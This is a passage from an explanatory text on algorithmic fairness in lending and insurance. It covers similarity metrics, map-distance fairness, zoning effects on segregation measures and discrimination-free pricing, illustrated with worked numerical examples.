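By the Earthmover theorem, removing the direction that predicts race reduces the largest permitted gap between the groups from 36 percentage points to 7. Location still has a weight of 0.30, so this policy differs from removing location. The lender must also now treat high scorers in North almost exactly like low scorers in South, because the removed direction accounts for nearly all of the difference between them. This can hurt the strongest applicants in the group the policy is supposed to help, since 56 of the 62 high scorers in North belong to group B.

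### Working with few judgments

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, ask what a regulator can guarantee from a small random sample of judgments, without assuming that the metric follows any formula. They can't protect every pair, so they protect averages over many sets of pairs. One set might contain every pair of low scorers with one person in each district. For each set S, they require that

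average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ

where f(x) is the model's prediction for person x and τ is a small tolerance.

Suppose the regulator compares only whole racial groups, and group P has better credit than group Q on average. The average distance between the groups is then large, so a lender can treat unqualified members of P better than qualified members of Q and still pass. Kim and colleagues therefore use a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as every set defined by a combination of a few yes/no features.

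If the people in a set are close together on average, most pairs in it also get individual protection. For example, suppose the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03. Then for at least 75% of the pairs, the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by at most (0.02 + 0.03)/0.25 = 0.20. This guarantee is fairly loose and doesn't cover the other 25% of pairs.

The number of judgments required is roughly proportional to

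log(number of sets) / (γτ²)

where γ is the share of sampled pairs that belong to the smallest set. Going from a thousand sets to a million only doubles the number of judgments, but halving the tolerance quadruples it. Fine-grained location is expensive too. In the two-district population, half of all pairs have one person in each district. In a city with 100 tracts of equal size, only 0.02% of random pairs have one person in each of two particular tracts, so comparing those tracts takes about 2,500 times as many judgments. A regulator can reduce this cost by deliberately sampling more of the pairs it cares about.

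Another way to collect fewer human judgments is to predict the missing ones. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks, such as researchers linked by shared papers. It first trains a model to give similar outputs to the pairs already marked as similar. It then uses those outputs to predict which other pairs are similar, marks the most likely ones and repeats. It also marks some pairs at random, to reach people about whom it has no judgments.

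On a network of co-authors, this cut a measure of unfairness by 91%, from 32,624 to 2,780, but the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On a network of medical papers, unfairness fell by 32% and F1 fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. The measure adds up differences in output between similar pairs, so a model can also lower it by giving everyone nearly the same output. The method from *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* reduced the measure to zero on another citation network, but F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.37.

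Salganik and colleagues had no experts either, and generated the "expert" judgments from similarities in the recorded features of people or papers. None of their six networks involved lending. If a lender used this method with addresses in the data, the program might learn that similar applicants tend to be neighbours and then rarely mark anyone in North as similar to anyone in South.

### Training a model to respect the metric

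A trained model can score new applicants, unlike Dwork and colleagues' linear program. A Mahalanobis metric can give the distance between any two of them, so later researchers usually build the metric into training.

Mukherjee and colleagues use a training method named SenSR. For each person in the training data, SenSR searches for an altered version of that person who is close to the original under the metric but for whom the model does much worse. It then trains the model to do well on these altered versions. If it succeeds, an auditor who changes irrelevant details about people will find that the model's performance hardly changes.

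One experiment used SenSR with a metric from EXPLORE on the Adult census data, which covers 48,842 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The consistency columns show how often the prediction stayed the same when only the named details about a person changed, where 1 means always.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Consistency: marital status | Consistency: race and gender |
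|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| SenSR and EXPLORE, with gender as an input | 79.4% | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| SenSR and EXPLORE, without gender | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.993 |

Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell by 3.5 to 4 percentage points, but gaps between groups shrank. The largest difference between men and women in how often the model correctly classified people in a given income class fell from 0.216 to 0.084.

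The metric is easier to criticise because it takes recorded incomes at face value. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled a man and a woman comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and any two people incomparable if they were in different ones. If discrimination has kept a woman's pay just below $50,000, she is labelled incomparable to a man who does the same work for $55,000.

Some lenders may want to keep their existing model and correct its output. Kim and colleagues show that their method can do this with only a sample of judgments and no access to the model's training data. They suggest that advertising platforms could let advertisers choose an audience and then use the method to impose fairness. However, the guarantee covers only the people whose predictions the method has corrected, so a lender would have to run it again for new applicants.

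Many researchers who develop training methods use a metric that no one has defended. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) can enforce their fairness constraints before, during or after training, and they chose Euclidean distance as their metric "for simplicity". They say a real application would need deep knowledge of the subject, and they aimed only to compare methods on equal terms.

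A lender that copied this default could make a serious mistake with location. Programmers often represent a district or postcode as a set of yes/no columns, one for each zone. Euclidean distance then puts two people in different zones at least √2 (about 1.41) apart. The Lipschitz condition sets no limit at distances above 1, so the lender could refuse everyone in North and truthfully report that its model was individually fair.

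Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also show how much depends on the way researchers measure success. They report the 99th percentile of the ratio between treatment and distance instead of the maximum, because the percentile is more stable. With 200 people, this ignores the 199 pairs with the highest ratios.

### Asking the public whether race, sex and age should count

All these methods need someone to decide which features judges should see. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, with an experiment about tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. They recruited people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, and 234 passed their attention checks.

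Each participant saw 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two people in a pair had very similar criminal records, but a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Participants judged whether the different ratings were fair. One group saw only four facts about each defendant's criminal history, and each of the other three groups also saw either race, sex or age.

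Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that if a feature belongs outside the similarity metric, showing it might lead people to excuse differences they would otherwise call unfair. They found no significant effect:

| What participants saw | Ratings | Called the difference fair |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 854 | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 798 | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 840 | 58.5% |
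| Criminal history and sex | 784 | 54.2% |

Even if we treat every rating as independent, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 7 when people see a defendant's race, so they don't show that race had no effect.

Few participants wrote explanations, but these were more revealing. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, participants called the difference unfair and said race had not affected their view. In 62% of the 66 that mentioned age, they used it to justify the difference, often because a younger person might be less mature or have more years in which to offend. When asked separately which inputs the model should use, 91.5% of participants accepted criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6% race.

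Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the metric should include age and sex but ignore race. This conclusion rests on legal and moral arguments rather than on the ratings, which were about the same for race and sex. US courts, for example, scrutinise racial classifications most strictly. And if two defendants were identical except for race, almost everyone would call it unfair to label the Black defendant high-risk and the white defendant low-risk. A metric that includes race could place the two defendants so far apart that this difference in treatment would not count as unfair.

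These are good arguments, but they don't depend on a survey. A regulator can use a survey to learn what people believe, how much they disagree and which cases divide them, and to test the assumptions behind a metric. In more than half of the ratings here, participants judged it fair to give opposite labels to people whom the researchers considered highly similar. Many participants therefore either saw an important difference in the records or didn't accept that similar defendants should get similar labels. A survey can't show that a majority is right about what should count. This one also didn't test location, so it provides little evidence about whether people would excuse a difference between two defendants from different neighbourhoods.

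### What judges do with an address

Suppose a regulator has decided that location should not count in a decision, but the judges can see addresses. Ana and Ben live in South, and Cara lives in North. All three have the same income and a repayment score of 0.8. The judges must say whether Ana is closer to Ben or to Cara. A judge who ignores location has to guess, so a fair panel would choose Ben about half the time. This panel vaguely feels that people from North are less reliable, and chooses Ben 60% of the time.

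To fix the scale, the regulator looks at another query. When the panel compares Ana with Ben and with Dev, who also lives in South but has a score of 0.4, it chooses Ben 90% of the time. The regulator rules that Ana and Dev are 0.4 apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the location weight is then

w = 0.4 × √( ln(0.6/0.4) / ln(0.9/0.1) ) = 0.17

The model therefore gives a move from South to North over 40% of the weight it gives the difference between the best and worst repayment scores. The largest permitted gap between groups A and B is 0.17 × 0.60, or about 10 percentage points. Even if the panel chose Ben just 52% of the time, the permitted gap would be almost 5 points, because the square root magnifies small preferences. Adding more judges with the same prejudice would not help, as Fleisher warned.

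Hiding the addresses fixes this particular problem because the judges can no longer tell Ben from Cara. Their answers split evenly, and w falls to 0.

But other details can reveal where people live. Suppose the files name each applicant's secondary school, and 90% of the people in each district went to the local one. Then 74% of group A and 26% of group B went to the southern school, so the dissimilarity index between schools is 0.48. If the judges apply the same prejudice to the school, the permitted gap is 0.17 × 0.48, or about 8 points, which is only 2 points smaller than it was before the address was hidden.

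Fitting the metric can also reintroduce location. If the judges see the school but the program's data contain only addresses, the program can best match the judges' answers by giving weight to the address.

Hiding addresses also removes information that a fair judge might use. If lenders once charged people in North higher interest rates, more of those borrowers may have missed payments, and a judge who doesn't know where they live has no reason to make allowances. Ilvento points out that judges often need sensitive information to decide what is fair.

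She suggests asking judges whether a sensitive feature should affect their answer. If they say no, other judges answer the same query with that feature removed or changed, and the regulator compares the results. With enough answers, the comparison would reveal whether the feature had influenced the first panel. To distinguish a 60% preference for Ben from an even split, the regulator would need about 390 answers with the addresses and 390 without, by the usual statistical standards. For a 52% preference, it would need nearly 10,000 of each.

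## Using distance on the map as the measure of similarity

A regulator who measures similarity by the distance between two homes can get it from a map and needs no panel of judges. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2022), in *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness*, built a version of individual fairness in which people who live close together count as similar, so a decision-maker must treat them similarly. They wanted to stop neighbours from being treated differently because a boundary runs between them. If a line on a map divides a "high-risk" district from a "low-risk" one, the families on either side may face very different insurance premiums, policing and chances of a home improvement loan.

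### Near a shop, or inside a zone

A shop that sends special offers to nearby customers chooses them by how far away they live. Shaham and colleagues imagine a new health food store in a rich neighbourhood that contacts its 100 nearest customers. People in a poorer neighbourhood next door may never hear from it because they live slightly too far away.

To prevent this, they divide each customer's distance from the shop by the farthest customer's distance, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Two customers' chances of an offer may then differ by no more than the difference between their numbers. If the farthest customer lives 10 km away, the numbers for customers at 1.50 km and 1.51 km differ by 0.001, so their chances can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

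The sharp cut-off disappears, but the poorer neighbourhood may still get no offers. Suppose the shop has 100 offers and 10,000 customers, spread evenly between 0 and 10 km away. It can give its closest customers a 14% chance of an offer and lower that by one percentage point every 100 metres, reaching zero at about 1.4 km. This satisfies the rule and uses up all the offers.

For insurance, policing and loans, no single reference point matters, so Shaham and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition to map coordinates. They measure the distance between two people as the straight-line distance between their homes.

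### Fair polynomials

Dwork and colleagues' linear program needs constraints for every pair of people, and 12,000 people make 72 million pairs. Shaham and colleagues avoid this by fitting a smooth curve to the scores that an existing model produces. The curve is a polynomial:

P(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ

Here x is a person's scaled distance from the reference point, and n is the degree of the polynomial. They call the curve c-fair if, for any two distances x and y,

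|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|

With c = 1, this is the original Lipschitz condition. A larger c lets the curve follow the model's scores more closely but allows neighbours to differ more.

To guarantee this for every pair, they only have to limit the coefficients. When x is between 0 and 1, the term aᵢxⁱ is never steeper than i|aᵢ|, so the whole curve is never steeper than the sum of these amounts. It is therefore enough to require

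|a₁| + 2|a₂| + … + n|aₙ| ≤ c

In practice, they give each coefficient its own limit, because standard software can handle that quickly:

|aᵢ| ≤ 6ic / ( n(n + 1)(2n + 1) )

For a polynomial of degree 2, the limits are 0.2c for a₁ and 0.4c for a₂, and 0.2c + 2 × 0.4c = c. Fitting the curve takes milliseconds. A lender can then score a new applicant by putting her distance into the formula.

These separate limits are stricter than they need to be. Together, they prevent any two points on the curve from differing by more than 3c/(2n + 1). With c = 1 and degree 10, the limit is about 14 percentage points across the whole map, although the Lipschitz condition would allow 100. A high-degree curve with a low c is therefore fair largely because it is nearly flat. This helps explain why Shaham and colleagues found that raising the degree without raising c made the fit worse.

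Additive models score a location by adding an east–west curve to a north–south curve. The sum is easy to constrain, but it can't change the scores in one corner of a city without also changing scores elsewhere at the same latitude or longitude.

### The 2022 experiments

Shaham and colleagues tested the reference-point version on 120,000 New York taxi trips, using trip length as the distance. They labelled a fare unfair if its price per kilometre was above the average for that hour, and trained a neural network to predict the label. In a test set of 12,000 trips, 32% of all pairs violated the Lipschitz condition. Fair polynomials with c = 1 reduced this to 0% but fit the network's scores less closely. A larger c improved the fit but brought violations back. The test shows that the mathematics works, but it changed only the network's predictions about the fares, not what passengers paid.

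The coordinate version divided Chicago into a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and used a model trained on crime reports from January to November 2015 to predict crime in December. Each cell was to receive a police budget in proportion to its score. Without correction, 56% of the pairs satisfied the condition. First-degree polynomials, which amount to a tilted plane, fitted the scores too badly to be useful. With polynomials of degree 15 and c above 10, over 70% of the pairs satisfied the condition.

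That is a modest gain, and c = 10 is a weak standard because it allows any difference between people who live more than a tenth of the map's width apart. An illustration in the paper's appendix uses c = 100, which allows any difference between people who live more than a hundredth of the width apart.

### Neighbours and groups

Suppose the people of South all live in one small town and the people of North in another, 0.9 of the map's width away. The location weight is then 0.9, so the earlier formula gives a largest permitted gap in approval rates between groups A and B of 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. A lender can reach this gap by approving 5% of applicants in South and 95% in North, which means approving 23% of group A and 77% of group B. With no fairness rule, a lender could create a gap of 60 points by approving everyone in North and no one in South, so measuring similarity by map distance reduces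 that gap by only a tenth.

The rule limits the gap between the groups more when the districts touch. Suppose South fills one half of the map and North the other, with people spread evenly across each. The most unequal policy allowed under c = 1 lowers the chance of approval steadily from 100% at one edge of the map to 0% at the other, so the groups' average approval rates differ by 50 points.

| Where people live | Largest gap with c = 1 | Largest gap with c = 10 |
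|---|---|---|
| Two towns, 0.9 of the map apart | 54 points | 60 points |
| Two adjoining districts, evenly populated | 30 points | 57 points |

With c = 10, the lender only has to make its sharp boundary gradual over a tenth of the map. This helps families near the line but does little for group B as a whole.

The scale of the map matters just as much. If the two towns are 9 km apart, they are 0.9 apart on a map 10 km wide but only 0.09 apart on a map 100 km wide, where the permitted gap falls to 5.4 points even though the borrowers are the same. If the farthest applicant sets the scale, adding one remote applicant can tighten the rule for everyone else. A regulator should therefore fix the scale in kilometres instead of letting it depend on who applies.

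The polynomial also uses only location as input. Next-door neighbours get nearly the same chance of a loan even if one has a repayment score of 0.8 and the other 0.4, while two people with identical records may get opposite decisions because one lives in North. This is almost the reverse of what Dwork and colleagues wanted from a metric for lending. A regulator could add the difference in repayment scores to the distance on the map, so that lenders could distinguish between neighbours. But this can only increase the measured distance between people, so it can't reduce the gap between the groups.

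### What Saxena and colleagues object to

Saxena and colleagues criticize this work, which shares an author, Cyrus Shahabi, with their own paper. They point out that neither definition includes a protected trait, so a decision-maker can satisfy the test while treating racial groups very differently, or fail it without harming any of them. They add that US law doesn't forbid decisions based on location alone, which limits the practical use of a test based only on location.

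Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition doesn't mention race either, but they left the metric open so that someone could choose it with racial groups in mind. Map distance can work where nobody has collected racial data. A regulator who prefers it can still account for race afterwards, by calculating the Earthmover distance between racial groups and rejecting the map if the permitted gap is too large.

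They also complain that researchers justify these methods by the link between location and race, but rarely show that the methods reduce racial bias. The 2022 experiments, for example, used no data on race or income. The calculations for the two-district population suggest that the benefit could range from half the gap to almost nothing, depending on c and on where people live. A particular lender could find out how large it is only by testing with racial data. The same three researchers later turned to fairness between groups in *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023).

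Their last objection concerns families who plan a move. With a clear school boundary, a low-income family can make sacrifices to live on the right side of it. If the boundary is fuzzy, they can't be sure what they are paying for. Wealthy families can avoid this uncertainty by buying a home in the middle of the good district or paying for a private school. Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that disadvantaged families already miss out on public benefits because they don't know the rules or find the application too complicated.

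A school authority could publish its formula, so that parents could look up an address and see, for example, a 60% chance of a place. That would address the complaint about secrecy, but a family that has spent its savings on moving there may still lose the lottery. Clear boundaries can also hurt poorer families, since parents bid up the price of homes just inside them. The objection is much weaker for insurance, because an insurer can vary its premium smoothly and still quote a definite price for every address. On balance, the objection seems a good reason not to blur school boundaries, but not a reason to keep sudden jumps in premiums.

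### Straight lines, roads and travel times

Measuring similarity on a map requires choosing a type of distance, such as straight-line or driving distance. Suppose two homes are 200 metres apart on opposite sides of a railway, and the nearest crossing makes the drive 2 km. If 10 km counts as a distance of 1, individual fairness allows the two households' chances of a given outcome to differ by up to 2 percentage points under straight-line distance and up to 20 under driving distance.

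Road distance is often more realistic, but history can make it a bad choice. Roberto (2015) describes a case from Detroit in *The Spatial Proximity and Connectivity (SPC) Method*. In the late 1930s, white families near Eight Mile Road couldn't get FHA mortgages because they lived too close to a Black neighbourhood. In 1941 a developer built a concrete wall between the two areas, and the FHA then approved mortgages on the white side. Under a straight-line metric, families on either side of the wall are almost identical, so a lender can't approve one and refuse the other. Under a road metric, the wall makes them less similar. Roberto uses road distance to capture the effect of barriers on segregation, but using it in a similarity metric could allow lenders to treat families differently because of the wall.

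Measuring distance by travel time requires more choices. Saxena and colleagues observe that two houses at the same road distance from a hospital may differ greatly in access to it because of traffic or poor public transport. If a journey between two homes takes 5 minutes by car and 40 by bus, and an hour counts as a distance of 1, the permitted difference is 8 percentage points using car times and 67 using bus times. Journeys can also take longer in one direction than the other, but a metric must give the same distance both ways, so someone has to decide how to combine the two times.

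Which distance to use depends on the decision. Travel time helps predict whether a customer will visit a shop, but a mortgage lender wants to know what a house would sell for, and none of these distances measures that directly.

It may not be obvious which location to use. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, argue that a single address misses the other places where people regularly spend time. In their example, a model uses movement data to decide on loans. It approves 40% of people who regularly visit the area around a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block, but 60% of everyone else. A test based on home addresses could miss this difference, because these people may not live near one another.

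### Same people, different zones

Many metrics and most audits divide the map into zones, and their results depend on where the boundaries are. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Results can change when the zones become larger or smaller, or when their boundaries move but their size stays the same.

The two-district population shows both effects. Suppose an official splits South into one zone with 80 As and 5 Bs and another with no As and 15 Bs. The dissimilarity index becomes

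D = ½ ( |0.80 − 0.05| + |0 − 0.15| + |0.20 − 0.80| ) = 0.75

Suppose the official instead draws two new zones, each made up of half of South and half of North. Each zone has 50 As and 50 Bs, so D is 0. The last column of the table gives the largest permitted gap for a metric that uses these zones with a location weight of 0.5, assuming repayment scores have the same distribution everywhere.

| Zones | As and Bs in each zone | D | Largest permitted gap |
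|---|---|---|---|
| South and North | 80 and 20; 20 and 80 | 0.60 | 30 points |
| South split in two | 80 and 5; 0 and 15; 20 and 80 | 0.75 | 37.5 points |
| Two mixed zones | 50 and 50; 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 points |

Although everyone still lives in the same place, a metric that uses the mixed zones protects applicants, because a lender must treat people in the same zone alike if their scores match. But the same zones are useless for an audit. A lender that ignores the metric and refuses everyone from North still approves exactly half the people in each mixed zone. An auditor who compares only the zones finds no difference, although the lender has approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

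An authority can also draw mixed zones on purpose. Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, devised an algorithm that gives every facility the same mix of groups while keeping average travel costs as low as possible. They tested it on part of Los Angeles with 78 school district offices and seven demographic groups. Travel costs rose significantly for every group, including the disadvantaged ones, and some zones broke into separate pieces. Ryzhov and colleagues consider this individually fair because the assignment depends only on where people live. But next-door neighbours can be assigned to different zones, which is what Shaham and colleagues were trying to prevent.

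A small shift in the boundaries can change D. Morrill (1991), in *On the Measure of Geographic Segregation*, drew three imaginary cities in which every square of a grid was entirely Black or entirely white, so D was 1 in all of them. When he moved the grid sideways by half a square, D fell to 0.90 in the city with one large Black area, 0.74 in the city with four, and 0.50 in the city with 25 scattered squares.

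Before the shift, D was the same for all these cities because it ignores how far apart the zones are. Morrill also describes an index by Jakubs, which uses the least total distance people would have to travel to even out the population. That index is half as high for the city with four areas as for the city with one large area, and a fifth as high for the city with 25. It is essentially the Earthmover distance with map distance as the metric. Map distance therefore permits smaller gaps in finely mixed cities than in cities with large, separate Black and white areas.

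Real data show a similar dependence on scale. Kramer, Cooper and colleagues (2010), in *Do measures matter?*, calculated Black-white segregation in 231 US metropolitan areas, defining each point's neighbourhood as a circle around it and varying the radius. Segregation was highest with a radius of 500 metres and fell as the radius grew to 4 km. On average, census tracts gave about the same result as a 2 km radius.

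### What to report

Anyone who applies a map-based metric should publish the kind of distance, the number of kilometres or minutes that counts as 1, the value of c and the location used for each person. If the metric uses zones, the regulator should fix them before seeing lenders' decisions and publish the permitted gap for those zones. Exact coordinates avoid the problem of drawing zones, but many datasets identify only a tract or postcode, so they already rely on zones that somebody has drawn.

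An auditor should repeat the test with zones of several sizes and positions, as both Saxena and colleagues and Lettich and colleagues recommend. Lettich and colleagues give an example of 52 people, 54% of whom receive a negative decision. In one small area the rate is 90%. If an auditor divides the map into two cells, the cell containing that area has a rate of 57%, which looks normal next to the overall 54%. Dividing the map into four strips reveals the problem only if the strips run in the right direction.

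Averaging these results into one number can be misleading. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested a measure that averages the variation between zones over many maps. They used one set of 10,000 randomly assigned decisions and another of 10,000 in which one half of the map had twice as many positive decisions as the other. The random set scored 0.0522 and the biased set 0.0431, so the biased set appeared fairer. The random decisions were unevenly scattered, and zones with only a few people often had extreme rates by chance.

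In loan data with an overall approval rate of 62%, one of the zones that contributed most to this measure had only five applicants, all rejected. At that rate, five applicants would all be rejected by chance about 0.8% of the time, so a map with thousands of small zones would have many such cases even without bias. Sacharidis and colleagues instead look for the region with the strongest evidence that decisions differ from those outside it, given the number of people, and then test whether chance could explain the difference.

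The auditor should therefore publish the number of people in each zone and the full range of results, including the maps on which the lender looks worst. Because a map can hide a racial gap completely, the auditor also needs approval rates by race and income, calculated without zones. Saxena and colleagues want researchers to report such figures before and after any correction, along with the accuracy lost by correcting.

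## Dropping location, protecting it, or keeping only the part that bears on risk

An insurer accused of charging one racial group more may reply that people in that group live in riskier places. Sometimes this is true, and if the insurer ignored the risk, people in safer places would have to pay for it. But an address also reveals race, so a premium that varies by district may charge people for their race as well as their risk. An invented case with known costs can show how much of the difference in premiums comes from each.

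Suppose everyone in the two-district population buys car insurance from the same company. Claims cost $100 a year for a basic customer. Car theft in South adds $10 for everyone who lives there. Members of group A cost another $30 on average through causes the company hasn't recorded, such as longer drives to work. The expected costs are therefore:

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $140 (80 people) | $130 (20 people) |
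| Group B | $110 (20 people) | $100 (80 people) |

The traditional benchmark for premiums is actuarial fairness, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) defines as charging each customer their expected losses. The company could do this by charging the four amounts in the table. It would then charge one neighbour $30 more than another because of race, and group A would pay $36 more than group B on average.

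### Charging by district and leaving race out

If the company deletes race from its files and charges each district its average cost, the premiums are

- South: 0.8 × $140 + 0.2 × $110 = $134
- North: 0.2 × $130 + 0.8 × $100 = $106

Theft explains only $10 of the $28 difference. The other $18, which is $30 × (0.8 − 0.2), arises because a customer in South is more likely to belong to group A. Group A pays $128.40 on average and group B pays $111.60. The $16.80 gap equals the $28 difference multiplied by the dissimilarity index of 0.60.

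Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, call this the unawareness price and give a general formula for it. Let x stand for the features the company may use, d for the protected trait, and μ(x, d) for the expected cost of a customer with both. Then

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d | x)

The last term is the share of customers with features x who belong to group d. The company never has to calculate this share, or even think about race, because the average cost in each district already reflects that share.

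Two neighbours in South pay the same whatever their race. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) uses the term "individual fairness" for a similar European Union rule that a man and a woman with the same risk profile must pay equal premiums. The company meets that standard for race, but a member of group B in South still has a complaint. She pays $134, more than the $110 she costs the company, partly because most of her neighbours belong to group A.

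Something similar can happen with real data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of a motor insurance portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on premiums.

### Dropping the address as well

If the company also deletes the address, it can't tell its customers apart. Their total cost is $24,000, so each of the 200 pays $120 and the gap between the groups disappears. But the premium also no longer reflects theft. Saxena and colleagues object to dropping proxies because a postcode can carry relevant information, such as local crime rates.

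A flat premium is also hard to sustain if competitors don't have to charge one. A rival can offer $110 in North, where customers cost $106 on average, and make $4 on each. The original company is left with South, where customers pay $120 but cost $134, so it has to raise its premium to $134. People in South then pay what they would have paid if the company had never dropped the address. To prevent this, a regulator would have to impose the flat premium on every insurer. Even then, insurers would make $14 on each customer in North and lose $14 on each customer in South, so they would have a reason to advertise only in North. A fund that moved money between insurers could remove this incentive, as risk adjustment does in some health insurance systems.

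Other information in the files, such as each customer's secondary school, may also reveal race. If 90% of the people in each district went to the local school, as in the earlier example, former pupils of the southern school cost the company $131.20 on average and those of the northern school $108.80, even though the school has no effect on claims. If the company charges these amounts, the gap between groups A and B is about $10.80, nearly two-thirds of the gap when it used addresses.

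Deleting the school would leave the same problem in other features. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports a simulation based on real mortgage data in which restricting an algorithm's inputs sometimes had little effect on disparities and could even widen price differences.

### Fitting the model with race, then averaging it out

Another approach is to use race to find out what location contributes by itself. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed such a method for models used to set prices or determine eligibility. They tested it on data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers and refers some of them to job-search services.

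For the insurance company, the method has two steps:

1. Fit a model of costs that includes both district and race. It finds $100 for everyone, $10 for living in South and $30 for belonging to group A.
2. When setting premiums, ignore the customer's own race and use the population average. Half the population belongs to group A, so everyone pays half of the $30, or $15.

The premium is therefore $115 in North and $125 in South. The $10 difference equals the cost of theft, and the gap between the groups is $10 × 0.60 = $6.

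Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as their own "discrimination-free" price, which they define as

h(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d)

This differs from the unawareness price only in the term P(d), which is group d's share of all customers. The company therefore uses the same racial mix for everyone, and an address can't change a premium by acting as a proxy for race. Once the model includes race and district, it also gives the school no weight, because the school never affected costs.

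The two steps also provide a test for proxies. In the two-district population, the estimate for living in South falls from $28 to $10 when the model includes race, and the $18 shift measures how far the address was standing in for race. Huang and Hooker (2026) apply this test to quoted premiums in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* and find that auditors have been calculating the margin of error incorrectly. Both estimates come from the same set of quotes, but auditors treat them as independent. This exaggerates the uncertainty about the shift, so an audit can miss real proxies.

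In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a customer's premium and expected cost.

| Premium | North | South | Average gap between A and B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, including race | $100 or $130 | $110 or $140 | $36.00 | $0 |
| By district, without race | $106 | $134 | $16.80 | $12.00 |
| Flat | $120 | $120 | $0 | $18.40 |
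| By district, with race averaged out | $115 | $125 | $6.00 | $15.00 |

Averaging race out makes premiums less accurate than simply charging by district, but more accurate than dropping the address. Pope and Sydnor make the same comparison in favour of their method. But the method doesn't solve the problem of competition. Customers in North pay $115 and cost $106, so a rival that is free to ignore the rule can still undercut the company there.

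In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie proposed two ways to remove proxy effects from the algorithms used in pretrial decisions. They found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms include variables correlated with race, and that these variables disadvantage Black defendants. Using data from New York City, they showed that both alternatives would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained.

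### When the total no longer adds up

In the two-district population, the new premiums still add up to $24,000. The total always stays the same if race and location each add a fixed amount to costs and the company averages over its actual customers. It can change if race and location interact, for example if theft costs more for one group than the other.

Lindholm and colleagues show this with an invented health insurance portfolio of 589 people, in which the protected trait is sex. Women make up 45% of customers but 85% of smokers, and they file claims more often than men among both smokers and non-smokers.

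| | Claims per person, ignoring sex | Claims per person, with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Most of the apparent effect of smoking arose because smokers were usually women. But the new predictions total only 110.77 claims, and there were 112. The company can make up the difference by adding the same amount to every premium or by raising them all by about 1%. It can also calculate the average as if women made up 48.3% of customers instead of 44.8%. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the actual shares the most natural choice but accepts that there may be good reasons to use others.

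Huang and Hooker mention a more serious problem, which is that a fair estimate of costs may not lead to fair prices. Suppose the company starts with the averaged premiums but charges people in South another $10 because they rarely shop around. The gap between the groups doubles to $12, although the cost model hasn't changed.

### Who gains and who pays

The method doesn't guarantee that the groups will pay similar amounts, though the word "discrimination-free" may suggest it. Suppose the thefts happen in North instead of South. Without race in the model, the company charges $124 in South and $116 in North, and group A pays $4.80 more than group B on average. With race averaged out, it charges $115 in South and $125 in North, and group B pays $6 more on average. The gap reverses because the low cost of group B no longer offsets the cost of theft in North.

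*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) states that removing proxy discrimination doesn't imply fairness between groups, or the reverse. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a case in which the protected trait doesn't help an insurer predict claims once it knows a customer's other features. A premium based on expected claims still fails statistical parity because one of those features is correlated with the trait. They add that parity would treat companies differently depending on who their customers are, which they consider a serious distortion of the market. A company whose customers resemble the two-district population couldn't charge for theft in South, but a competitor with the same racial mix in both districts could.

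Group B may object to averaging race out because its members pay more than they cost the insurer. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, measure this by comparing each group's premiums with its expected costs. Members of group B overpay by an average of $9.60 if the company charges by district without race, by $15 if it averages race out, and by $18 if it charges a flat premium. If the $30 comes from longer drives to work, group B is paying for other people's driving. A regulator who supports averaging has to defend this transfer, perhaps by arguing that nobody should pay more because other members of their race tend to cost more.

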